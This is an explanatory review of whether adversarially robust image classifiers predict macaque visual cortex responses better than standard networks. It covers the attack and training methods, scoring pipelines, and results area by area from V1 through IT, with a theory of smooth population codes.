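# Adversarial Robustness and Agreement with Primate Visual Cortex

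## Adversarial perturbations, the visual pathway and how models are scored against neurons

Artificial neural networks that classify photographs have a weakness that people do not appear to share. Someone who knows a network's weights can compute a change to an image that a person barely notices but that makes the network label a dog as a truck. Machine learning researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and they call a network robust if its answers mostly stay the same under the perturbations they try. Neuroscientists use the same networks to predict how neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys respond to images. Since the mid-2010s, networks that learned only to recognize objects have been among the most accurate predictors of these responses.

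If primate vision is as steady as it seems, a network that predicts neurons well but fails under a faint perturbation must differ from cortex in some way that matters. Do networks trained to resist perturbations fit recordings from cortex better than ordinary networks do? Does imitating cortex, for instance by putting a fixed simulation of the first visual area in front of the trainable layers, make a network robust? And are the neurons themselves as steady as the argument assumes? There is already reason to doubt that they are, since Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, found that neurons late in the macaque visual pathway are about as sensitive to small, well-aimed perturbations as the units of robust networks.

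### What counts as a small change

A digital image is a list of numbers. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, usually take color images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), so each image has 150,528 values. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the image x.

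To choose δ, the attacker needs a measure of how wrong the network is. That measure is the loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the problem as a constrained maximization:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

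The number ε is the perturbation budget. Without it the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the picture of the dog with one of a truck.

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of δ, and the literature on cortex mostly uses two of them. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 4/255 in l-infinity therefore lets every one of the 150,528 values move by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total and leaves the attacker free to spread it or concentrate it. The two can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order:

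| Change to a 224 × 224 color image, values from 0 to 1 | l2 size | l-infinity size |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by 1/1020 | 0.38 | 0.25/255 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | 255/255 |
| Every value by about 2/255 | 3 | 2/255 |
| Every value by 4/255 | 6.1 | 4/255 |
| Every value by 32/255 | 48.7 | 32/255 |

The single pixel comes to 1.73, the square root of 3, because each of its three color values changes by 1. An attacker with an l2 budget of 3 could turn three pixels from black to white, or change the whole image by an amount that nobody would see. Neither norm therefore measures visibility. Mądry and colleagues treat the l-infinity budget as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and say that better notions of similarity remain to be found. The table also shows that experiments all described as "adversarial" have used budgets that differ by more than a factor of a hundred.

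### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Nobody can solve the maximization exactly for a deep network of this size, so attackers approximate a solution step by step. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, sometimes called projected gradient ascent because here it increases the loss. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each of the 150,528 values, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The procedure runs as follows.

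1. Start from the image plus a random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current, perturbed image.
3. Take a small step uphill. Under an l-infinity budget, raise every value whose gradient is positive by a fixed amount α and lower every value whose gradient is negative by the same α. Under an l2 budget, move a fixed distance along the gradient itself.
4. Project back into the budget. For l-infinity this means clipping each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For l2 it means leaving δ alone if its norm is at most ε, and otherwise multiplying it by ε/‖δ‖.
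5. Repeat from step 2, then try again from other random starts and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one l-infinity step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Studies vary a good deal in how thoroughly they search for adversarial perturbations. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, used 20 steps, each one tenth of the perturbation budget. Guo and colleagues ran 250 steps from each of 100 random starts for every artificial unit they tested.

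Any such search might miss a worse perturbation, so a network's accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on its true worst-case accuracy. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the search misses by starting the climb from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based methods rarely miss much, though it proves nothing about other methods. A stronger attack can still lower the measured accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robust ResNet-101, at an l-infinity budget of 4/255, classified 46.5% of images correctly under 100 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of several attacks.

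Step 2 requires full knowledge of the network, so researchers call this a white-box attack. The same method works on any quantity with a computable gradient. If the attacker replaces the loss with the activation of one unit inside the network, the result is the perturbation that changes that activation the most. Experimenters can't compute a gradient for a living neuron, so they must build a model of the neuron and attack the model instead. How well the perturbation works on the neuron depends on how good the model is.

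Adversarial training turns the attack into a method of defense. Mądry and colleagues put the maximization inside the ordinary training problem:

minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The trainer takes a batch of images, perturbs each with a few steps of projected gradient descent against the network's current weights, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, with their original labels. Each batch needs new perturbations because the weights change after every update. Kong and colleagues estimate that using K steps of projected gradient descent per batch can make training K + 1 times slower. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images.

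A network trained this way is a robust model, and one trained without it is a standard model. Robustness is a matter of degree. Reznik and colleagues took four classifiers from recent work. The strongest, a Swin-L trained at an l-infinity budget of 4/255, reached 79.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The test budget matters as much as the training budget. Kong and colleagues compared 40 networks, most of them standard, using attacks in three norms, including l-infinity with a budget of only 1/1020 and l2 with a budget of 0.15. Larger budgets would have reduced most of the networks to chance. A "more robust" network in such a study may therefore tolerate a change of only a quarter of a brightness step.

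### From the retina to inferior temporal cortex

Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain. They continue through areas V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT), along the lower side of the temporal lobe. The cortical areas from V1 to IT form the ventral stream. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) estimate a delay of about 10 milliseconds between successive areas, so that much of IT is responding selectively about 100 milliseconds after an image appears. They take this first wave of activity to be largely feedforward, which is partly why a feedforward network looks like a reasonable model of it. The ventral stream is particularly important for recognition. Damage to its early part blinds the animal in part of the visual field,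 while damage to IT can impair the ability to tell complex objects apart even when sight is intact.

Neurons at the two ends of the stream respond to very different things. A V1 neuron responds to an edge or a grating at a particular orientation within its receptive field, the patch of the visual field in which a stimulus can affect it. This patch is small, less than a degree or so across near the center of gaze. The response of simple cells depends on exactly where the edge falls, while complex cells tolerate small shifts. The usual mathematical description of the preferred pattern is a Gabor function, a grating that fades out toward its borders. However, according to *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, many V1 neurons are neither simple nor complex cells, and the classical models often fail on natural images.

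IT neurons have receptive fields that average between 10 and 25 degrees across, depending on the study, and they respond to moderately complex combinations of features. DiCarlo and colleagues present a typical neuron that responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object pictures, and those pictures had no obvious feature in common. They reject the popular description of IT neurons as face or hand detectors for most of these cells. The population carries the information about objects, and a weighted sum of the spike counts of a few hundred IT neurons is enough to identify the object an animal is looking at, even when the object changes position or size. Guo and colleagues accordingly treat IT as a loose counterpart of a network's last layer before the classifier.

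### Recording from a fixating macaque

Researchers record these responses with electrode arrays in monkeys trained to hold their gaze on a fixed point, so that each image lands on the same part of the retina. The electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. For IT, Guo and colleagues used two implanted Utah arrays (small grids of short needles), each with nearly a hundred channels. They showed each image for 100 milliseconds, followed by 100 milliseconds of gray, and counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. The window starts late because the signal takes time to reach IT. An electrode often picks up several neighboring neurons at once, so the unit of analysis is a neural site, not necessarily a single cell.

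Recordings in V1 use the same approach with different equipment. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) lowered a 32-channel linear array through the layers of V1 in two macaques. They showed each image for 60 milliseconds, with no gap between images, and counted spikes from 40 to 100 milliseconds after each image appeared. They isolated 262 single neurons in 17 sessions and kept the 166 whose responses depended enough on the image. Kong and colleagues later used these recordings to compare robust and standard models.

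The filter that Cadena and colleagues applied reflects a problem with all such data, which is that a neuron's spike count varies between presentations of the same image. Researchers usually repeat each image and average the responses, but each repeat takes time with the animal, so there are never enough repeats.

### Fitting and scoring an encoding model

An encoding model joins a network to a neural site. The network keeps the weights it learned from its own task. The researcher shows it the images the monkey viewed, reads out the activations φ(x) of one layer, and fits a weighted sum of them to the responses of the site:

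predicted response to x = w · φ(x) + b

Only the weights w and the constant b come from neural data. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, call the result a "synthetic neuron".

A layer may have many thousands of activations while the experiment has only a few thousand images, so plain regression would fit the noise in the responses. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes a common way to avoid this. The researchers had the responses of 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT to 2,560 images of objects pasted on natural backgrounds. They used principal component analysis to reduce the layer's activations to 1,000 dimensions. They then fitted each site by partial least squares, which regresses the responses on a small number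 of combinations of the inputs (here 25), chosen because they vary together with the responses. They fitted on 90% of the images and predicted the remaining 10%, rotating through ten such splits. A site's score is Pearson's correlation between its predicted and actual responses on the held-out images, and an area's score is the median over its sites. For most networks, the researchers repeat this for many layers and use the best-scoring layer to represent the area.

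This score is the network's neural predictivity. Most groups correct it for noise, since no model can predict a neuron's random variation from one repeat to the next. Kong and colleagues divide the correlation by the square root of the neuron's reliability, which they estimate from how well its responses agree across repeats. In the V1 recordings of Cadena and colleagues, the median reliability was 0.428, so even a perfect model would reach a raw correlation of only about 0.65 (the square root of 0.428) on a typical neuron. A raw correlation of 0.33 would then become a corrected score of about 0.5. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the final score depend substantially on the noise estimate.

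DiCarlo and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the field was still poor at predicting how IT neurons respond to new images. Two years later, Yamins and colleagues' best network explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. An intermediate layer of the same network explained 51.7% in V4. For V1, Cadena and colleagues reached 51.6% with the fifth of the sixteen convolutional layers of VGG-19, a standard object classifier. These scores are percentages of variance, which is roughly the square of a correlation, so 49% corresponds to a correlation of 0.7. Readers comparing papers need to check which measure each one reports. Seemingly minor choices can also change the result. When Cadena and colleagues changed how many degrees of the visual field they assumed the network's input covers, the best layer shifted.

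Neural predictivity is averaged over ordinary test images that differ greatly from one another. An adversarial perturbation is the worst single direction in the 150,528-dimensional space around one image, and a random set of photographs will almost never contain it. A layer can therefore predict neurons well on average even if its responses change drastically under attack, as they do in standard models. An encoding model built on such a layer has the same weakness.

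### Brain-Score

Different laboratories use different images, neurons and regressions, which makes their scores hard to compare. Brain-Score is a public platform that applies the same tests to every model submitted to it. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, define a benchmark as a data set together with the steps for repeating the experiment on a model and the metric for comparing the outcomes. A model must accept images as pixels and have a fixed assignment of its layers to brain areas. According to *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024), the public neural tests use one set of recordings from 2013 for V1 and V2 and another from 2015 for V4 and IT, and a further test compares the model's choices with behavior. Researchers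 still use these scores as a general measure of brain-likeness, for example in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026).

A single overall ranking deserves some suspicion. Across 80 models and 69 of the platform's metrics, *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) reports an average correlation between metrics of only 0.198. Behavior accounted for 95.25% of the variance in the overall average and neural predictivity for 33.33%, so a model could rise in the ranking without predicting neural responses any better.

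The scores for individual areas, by contrast, barely separate the models. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared markedly different trained networks with macaque neurons, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. V1 was the exception, and the three networks that scored highest there all had a simulated V1 built into their first stage. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) similarly found that a wide range of vision models reached comparable scores against brain scans of people watching videos. If robust models have an advantage in V2, V4 or IT, it will probably be a few hundredths.

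## Whether robust models predict macaque recordings better

The most direct way to look for a link between robustness and agreement with cortex is to take existing trained networks and check whether those that better withstand attack also better predict the same recordings. In V1 they do, on two separate sets of neurons. Robust models also predict V2 better, though mostly because they do better on the V2 neurons that behave like V1 neurons. The evidence for V4 and IT is more limited, and the most careful comparison found no advantage for robust models.

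### V1

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) reports that networks' accuracy under adversarial attack correlated with the share of variance they explained in macaque V1 responses (r = 0.85). The study compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 single V1 neurons in macaques that had viewed 450 images of synthetic textures and noise, each 4 degrees wide. Twenty-seven of the networks had no adversarial training. The other three were versions of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, adversarially trained with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 in l-infinity and 3 in l2. The researchers measured each network's average accuracy under three projected gradient descent attacks, with budgets of 1/1020 in l-infinity, 0.15 in l2 and 40 in l1 (the sum of the absolute changes).

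The correlation is more informative when the three robust networks are excluded, because three points at the far end of a plot can produce a high correlation by themselves. Without them it was 0.73, so even among networks that had not been adversarially trained, those that fit V1 better kept more of their accuracy under attack. The correlation rose to 0.94 when Dapello and colleagues divided accuracy under attack by accuracy on clean images, so it did not arise because some networks were simply better classifiers. With perturbations four times as large, the correlation was 0.82, but this figure deserves less weight. Attacks of that size left little variation among the standard networks, so it mainly reflects the gap between them and the three robust ones.

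Kong and colleagues found a similar result with different neurons and images. They used Cadena and colleagues' recordings of 166 neurons responding to 6,250 images, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images that matched the photographs' features in VGG-19. They compared 26 standard networks with 14 trained for robustness, using either adversarial training or one of three related methods. The networks' accuracy under attack correlated with how well they predicted V1 responses (R = 0.772), and the correlation held with a different regression method.

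Kong and colleagues' matched pairs are more useful than their correlation because the robust and standard models in each pair share an architecture and differ mainly in training method. The robust ResNet-50 had an l2 training budget of 3, and the robust ResNet-18 had an l-infinity budget of only 0.5/255. In both pairs the robust version predicted V1 better (p < 0.01), and for ResNet-50 the advantage appeared in most of the individual neurons. A wide range of other training budgets gave the same result. They calculated the p-value by resampling the neurons 10,000 times, so it supports the claim that the advantage would hold for other V1 neurons. It provides little evidence about other architectures, since they tested only two in this way.

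A model can fit V1 well without adversarial training, or any training at all. Dapello and colleagues built a bank of fixed Gabor filters with parameters drawn from published measurements of V1 neurons. It explained 37.5% of the variance in the 102 neurons, more than any of the networks with standard ImageNet training and in the middle of the range of the three robust networks. The fit depended heavily on the parameters, as the same kind of model explained only 29.6% with those that Cadena and colleagues had used.

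### V2

Brain-Score's V2 test uses 103 neurons from the same experiments as those 102 V1 neurons, with the same 450 images. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli, 2023) lists scores for robust and standard versions of two architectures. Adversarial training with an l2 budget of 3 raised the explained variance from 0.353 to 0.397 for AlexNet, a small early network, and from 0.320 to 0.402 for ResNet-50. The standard deviation across data splits was about 0.01, so these differences are real, and ResNet-50's is large for an area where most networks score about the same.

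Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves the fit to V2 mainly through the neurons that resemble those in V1. To identify these neurons, they predicted every V2 neuron with a hand-built model of V1 that filters the image at several scales and orientations and pools the results locally. They labeled the quarter of the neurons that this model fit best "V1-like" and the quarter that it fit worst "V2-like". The model explained at least 57% of the variance of each V1-like neuron and at most 4% for each V2-like neuron. It predicted the V1-like neurons better than all the standard networks did, but worse than the robust AlexNet. Every model predicted the V2-like neurons poorly.

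They also tested the property that best distinguishes V2 from V1. V2 neurons respond more strongly to a natural texture, such as tree bark, than to noise with the same spectrum (the same amount of contrast at each spatial frequency and orientation). V1 neurons show no such preference. For each neuron and each of 15 families of texture, the size of the effect is

texture modulation = (response to texture − response to noise) / (response to texture + response to noise)

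Some families produce a larger effect than others, so the researchers averaged the effect over neurons, ranked the families by its size, and compared each model's ranking with the ranking from the recordings. The rank correlation was below 0.6 for both the robust and the standard AlexNet. Adversarial training raised the network's overall V2 score but did not bring its ranking of the families any closer to that of the neurons.

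The paper's own model reached 0.90 on the same test and explained 0.417 of the V2 variance, slightly more than either robust network. It consists of the first two layers of AlexNet. Each layer has its own training objective, to respond similarly to two distorted versions of the same image patch, and the second layer gets larger patches and stronger distortions. The training uses no adversarial perturbations. Matching V2, like matching V1, therefore doesn't require adversarial training.

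In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) extended this approach to three stages, for V1, V2 and V4. They made short artificial videos by sliding and resizing a crop window over a photograph. Each stage learns to respond similarly to the frames of one video and differently to different videos. The objective is a simplified form of manifold capacity, which measures how many groups of responses, here one group per video, a population of neurons can keep linearly separable. The resulting model predicted responses in all three areas about as well as a robust AlexNet and better than a standard one.

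Yerxa and colleagues scored the robust AlexNet again as a baseline and found that it predicted both V1 and V2 significantly better than the standard version. They reported that it ranked third of 450 models on Brain-Score's V2 test. Their use of the same published network weights and the same neurons as Parthasarathy and colleagues weakens this confirmation. Two independent sets of recordings support the V1 advantage of robust models, but the evidence for the V2 advantage comes largely from one set of 103 neurons, recorded in animals that saw only textures and noise.

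### Averages over all of Brain-Score

The relationship is much weaker when researchers average neural scores over areas and benchmarks. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared the scores of 118 Brain-Score networks on 106 benchmarks with their accuracy under AutoAttack at l-infinity budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. In an enlarged January 2026 version with 144 networks, the average neural score explained 9.4% of the variance in accuracy at the smallest budget, 4.0% at the middle budget and 2.9% at the largest, where the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The 9.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, whereas Dapello and colleagues had found 0.85 for V1 alone, using attacks that included the same smallest budget.

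The correlations varied widely around the average. In the first version, Hoak and colleagues found that some benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness, while the V1 and V2 scores on the texture recordings were among the strongest positive correlates. They took this as a sign that robustness is related to how networks handle texture. A more modest reading seems safer, because these two benchmarks measure ordinary neural predictivity and the animals in that experiment happened to be shown textures. When Parthasarathy and colleagues tested a response to texture directly, adversarial training made no difference. The benchmark results do confirm, on a larger and more varied set of networks, that the link is concentrated in the early visual areas.

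### Decision variable correlation in V4 and IT

For the higher areas, the most informative comparison uses a different measure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2026) tests whether two observers, which can be monkeys or networks, find the same images easy and the same images hard to classify. The idea comes from signal detection theory, in which an observer chooses between two categories by comparing one internal quantity, the decision variable, with a threshold. Two observers can both classify 90% of images correctly and still disagree completely about which images are borderline.

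Qian and colleagues estimate the decision variables, such as those for boats and cars, from recorded activity without asking the animal to choose anything.

1. Collect both observers' responses to every boat and every car. For a monkey these are spike counts in V4 and IT, averaged over 50 repeats. For a network they are the activations of the last layer before the classifier's output.
2. Reduce both sets of responses to the same number of dimensions by principal component analysis. Some networks have millions of activations in this layer and there are only 800 images of boats and cars, so without this step far too many directions would separate the categories by luck.
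3. For each observer separately, use linear discriminant analysis to find the one direction in this reduced space that best separates boats from cars.
4. Project every image onto that direction. Its position is the decision variable. A boat far out on the boat side is an easy boat, and a boat near the middle is one that the observer might take for a car.
5. Correlate the two observers' decision variables across the boats, and then across the cars. If the two categories were in one pool, any two competent observers would correlate highly just because both can tell boats from cars.
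6. Repeat this for all 28 pairs that eight categories allow, and average the 56 correlations.

Noise in the recordings pulls these correlations toward zero. To correct for it, Qian and colleagues split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and compute a decision variable from each half. With A₁ and A₂ for the halves of one observer, B₁ and B₂ for those of the other, and r for Pearson's correlation, the decision variable correlation (DVC) is

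DVC = [ r(A₁,B₁) · r(A₁,B₂) · r(A₂,B₁) · r(A₂,B₂) ]^(1/4) / [ r(A₁,A₂) · r(B₁,B₂) ]^(1/2)

The numerator measures agreement between observers, and the denominator measures each observer's consistency. If halves of the data from different observers typically correlate at 0.2, and halves from the same observer at 0.5, the corrected value is 0.4. The correction assumes that the noise is independent between halves.

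The recordings came from two macaques that passively viewed 3,200 images of objects against natural backgrounds, 400 from each of eight categories. Each animal contributed 100 neurons from V4 and IT combined, enough for a linear classifier to pick the right category more than 90% of the time.

| Observers compared | Mean DVC |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys, V4 and IT combined | 0.57 |
| The two monkeys, V4 only | 0.63 |
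| The two monkeys, IT only | 0.41 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 ± 0.05 |
| 9 robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 ± 0.02 |
| 13 networks with larger training sets, with the monkeys | 0.24 ± 0.05 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 ± 0.09 |

The difference between 0.27 and 0.29 is too small to show that adversarial training does harm, but there is no sign that it helps. There was plenty of room for improvement, since the networks are only about halfway to the agreement between the two monkeys. Surprisingly, robust networks with different architectures agree with one another more closely than the monkeys do (last row), and they agree less with standard networks than standard networks agree with one another. Adversarial training seems to push networks toward a common way of sorting objects that differs from the monkeys' way.

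Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but this loss probably isn't hiding a benefit of robustness. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' tests, the robust AlexNet classified 39.9% of ImageNet images correctly and the standard one 59.0%. However, among the 43 standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower DVCs with the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). This trend suggests that the robust networks' lower accuracy, if it had any effect, raised their scores.

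Three limitations are better reasons for caution. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that 100 neurons from each of two animals is not much data. The nine robust networks were not robust versions of the 43 standard ones, so the comparison lacks the control that makes Kong and colleagues' matched pairs convincing. Qian and colleagues also represented every network by its last layer before the output, not by the best-fitting layer for each area. Because V4 is an intermediate area, this analysis would miss any improvement that adversarial training makes to a network's middle layers as models of V4.

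One recent result, however, favors robust training. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) measures how much of a target brain's responses a model recovers, relative to how much a second brain recovers. In its survey of ResNet-50s, one with l2 adversarial training scored higher than those with ordinary supervised training, self-supervised training, or training on images paired with text. This was a side analysis with only one robust network, so it is much weaker evidence than the comparison of nine, but it does suggest that the result depends on the choice of measure.

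### Why the answer depends on the area and the measure

Part of the difference between early and late areas is probably real. Adversarial training penalizes a network for reacting to faint pixel-level changes, and the local filters in the early layers are the first thing this penalty can alter. Much of what V1 neurons do is local filtering. Kong and colleagues found that units in robust networks preferred spatial frequencies somewhat closer to those that V1 neurons prefer. It is much less obvious why resistance to faint pixel changes should make a network confuse the same boats with the same cars as a monkey does.

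The regression behind neural predictivity also obscures differences between networks. It can combine thousands of activations to predict one neuron, and it can give almost no weight to features that the neuron lacks. A network with many brittle features and some V1-like ones can therefore still score well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021), which compares networks with human IT, shows how much fitting can improve the match. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and fitting the features to the brain data improved the match by a further 124%.

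To limit this freedom, Yerxa and colleagues let the regression use only a fixed number of network units per neuron, from 5 to 1,000. The trained networks differed most clearly from an untrained one when that number was small. In V1, an untrained AlexNet approached the predictivity of the standard trained one only when the regression could use hundreds of units per neuron. Much of a high predictivity score can thus come from the regression rather than the network.

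Scores in the higher areas have also stopped rising. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found on three benchmarks that agreement with primate perception and neural responses levels off, and sometimes falls, as networks approach or pass human accuracy. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025) reports that larger models agree better with behavior, but their agreement with neurons saturates. *Only Brains Align with Brains* uses the spread of scores between human subjects to decide when two models count as equivalent, and by this standard many quite different models are equivalent. If nearly all networks end up at the same IT score, we should expect robust and standard ones to tie, whether or not they process images alike. They may still differ in ways that matter. Experimenters have found that models that predict IT equally well can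 differ in how well they control the neurons, and *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that robust and standard models respond differently to small, targeted changes.

DVC avoids the ceiling but measures something narrower than neural predictivity. Neural predictivity counts all the variance in a neuron's responses, whereas DVC counts only differences between images of the same category, along the one direction that separates the two categories. Suppose that an IT neuron's responses to boats depend mostly on the boat's position and size. A network that encodes position and size will then predict the neuron well, even if the boats that are borderline for the network are entirely different from those that are borderline for the monkey. So a robust network could predict V4 or IT neurons better than a standard network without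 having a higher DVC. Qian and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of DVC with other measures to future work.

The recordings also used different images. The V2 results and half of the V1 results come from responses to textures and noise. The other V1 recordings used photographs and synthetic images based on them, and the V4 and IT recordings used objects on natural backgrounds. The studies also assume different widths for the network's visual field, such as 8 degrees for Dapello and colleagues and 6.4 for Kong and colleagues. Any comparison between areas therefore also compares different experiments. Testing matched robust and standard networks on both measures in all four areas would help a great deal.

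### What a correlation across networks cannot show

The V1 correlation is strong, but the 30 networks that Dapello and colleagues tested were not a random sample. Several come from the same few families, such as ResNet, VGG and DenseNet. Networks in the same family share filter sizes, connection patterns and training recipes, and any of these could affect both the V1 score and the accuracy under attack. Treating the networks as 30 independent observations makes the p-value of about 2 in a billion smaller than it should be.

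The correlation also doesn't establish cause. The matched pairs of Kong and colleagues partly support one direction, that making a network robust makes it more like V1, because in each pair the V1 score changed with the training method. Testing the reverse claim, that making a network more like V1 makes it robust, requires an experiment that changes the similarity to V1 and then measures robustness. Dapello and colleagues did this by putting their filter bank in front of trainable networks.

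These studies also don't test whether V1 neurons themselves resist adversarial perturbations, because none of the animals saw a perturbed image. A robust network could predict responses to ordinary images better than a standard one even if the neurons were more or less sensitive to perturbations than the robust network's own units.

A network that predicts V1 well may not be robust. Adversarial noise training exposes a network to random noise from a distribution that another network adjusts to be as confusing as possible, whereas standard adversarial training computes a perturbation for each image. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that an AlexNet trained with adversarial noise predicted V1 about as well as the adversarially trained AlexNet. Dapello and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial noise and artificially stylized images against white-box attacks, in which the attacker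 knows the network's weights, and found it hardly more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. This is not a clean counterexample, because the two noise-trained networks differ in architecture and partly in training, but it suggests that training can bring a network closer to V1 without giving it much protection against such attacks.

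## Two explanations of the link in V1

The networks that best withstand adversarial attacks also tend to best predict the responses of V1 neurons. One proposed explanation is smoothness. If a population's responses change only gradually as the image changes, no small perturbation can have a large effect. Another is that V1 and robust networks both give less weight than standard networks to the finest detail in an image. The evidence for both explanations comes partly from correlations across networks. Researchers have since trained networks to have each property and then attacked them, and neither property explains as much as its supporters had hoped.

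### Smooth responses and the eigenspectrum

Suppose an experimenter records many neurons while an animal views thousands of images. The neurons' responses to each image form one point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these points spread out most, then the perpendicular direction with the next largest spread, and so on. The eigenspectrum is the list of variances along these directions, in decreasing order. If the first direction holds all the variance, every neuron carries the same signal. If all the variances are equal, the neurons are uncorrelated and the population can carry the most information.

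Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found a spectrum between these extremes. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 while the animals viewed 2,800 natural images. The variances followed a power law,

variance of component n ∝ n^(−α)

with an exponent α close to 1. Photographs have a power-law spectrum of their own, but the neurons did not simply inherit it, because the result persisted when the researchers removed that structure from the images.

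They also proved that if the stimuli vary along d dimensions and the responses change smoothly with the stimulus, the spectrum must decay with an exponent α greater than 1 + 2/d. With a slower decay, two almost identical images can produce very different responses. For natural images, d is so large that this limit is about 1. Mouse V1 therefore seemed to carry as much information as a smooth code allows. One would expect a network with an exponent well below 1 to be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

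The case d = 1 shows where the bound comes from. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, work it through for a stimulus that is a single angle θ, such as the orientation of a line. Let the population have two components for each whole-number frequency n:

n^(−α/2) cos nθ and n^(−α/2) sin nθ

Their squares add up to n^(−α), so the variances follow the power law. To see how much the responses change when θ changes slightly, differentiate both components:

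−n^(1−α/2) sin nθ and n^(1−α/2) cos nθ

These squares add up to n^(2−α). Differentiation has multiplied the variance at frequency n by n², because a fast wave changes more than a slow one when θ moves by the same amount. The squared sensitivity of the whole population is the sum over all frequencies:

S = 1^(2−α) + 2^(2−α) + 3^(2−α) + …

A sum of terms n^(−p) is finite only if p is greater than 1. Here p is α − 2, so α must be greater than 3, which is 1 + 2/d for d = 1. With 1,000 frequencies, the sums come to:

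| Exponent α | Total variance | Squared sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1,000 |

Lowering the exponent from 4 to 2 increases the total variance by about half and the squared sensitivity by a factor of about 600. The extra sensitivity comes from components that each hold a tiny share of the variance.

In d dimensions, the number of waves up to frequency k grows as k^d, so component n has a frequency of only about n^(1/d). Differentiation then multiplies its variance by n^(2/d), and the sum converges only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. The limit is 2 for two dimensions and 1.2 for ten.

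The theorem strictly applies only to an infinite population. Any real network has finitely many units and a finite sensitivity, so a low exponent is at most a warning sign. Under the theorem, a smooth code must have a steep spectrum, but the converse does not hold. For example, a population with only the two components cos 1000θ and sin 1000θ has the steepest possible spectrum, since every later variance is zero, yet its squared sensitivity is a million. The exponent describes how variance is distributed over components, not which image features those components encode.

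### The spectra of macaque V1 and of robust networks

Kong and colleagues tested the theory on the same recordings of 166 macaque V1 neurons that they used to score networks. Ordinary principal component analysis would count the neurons' random variability as variance, so they used a cross-validated version that Stringer and colleagues developed. It splits the repeats of each image into two halves, finds the components in the first half, and projects both halves onto them. Multiplying the two projections for each image and adding up the products gives the variance. Noise that is independent between the halves averages out, leaving the part of the response that depends on the image.

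The macaque exponent was slightly above 1. Kong and colleagues warn that 166 neurons may be too few for a stable estimate. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* also reports evidence of power laws in people.

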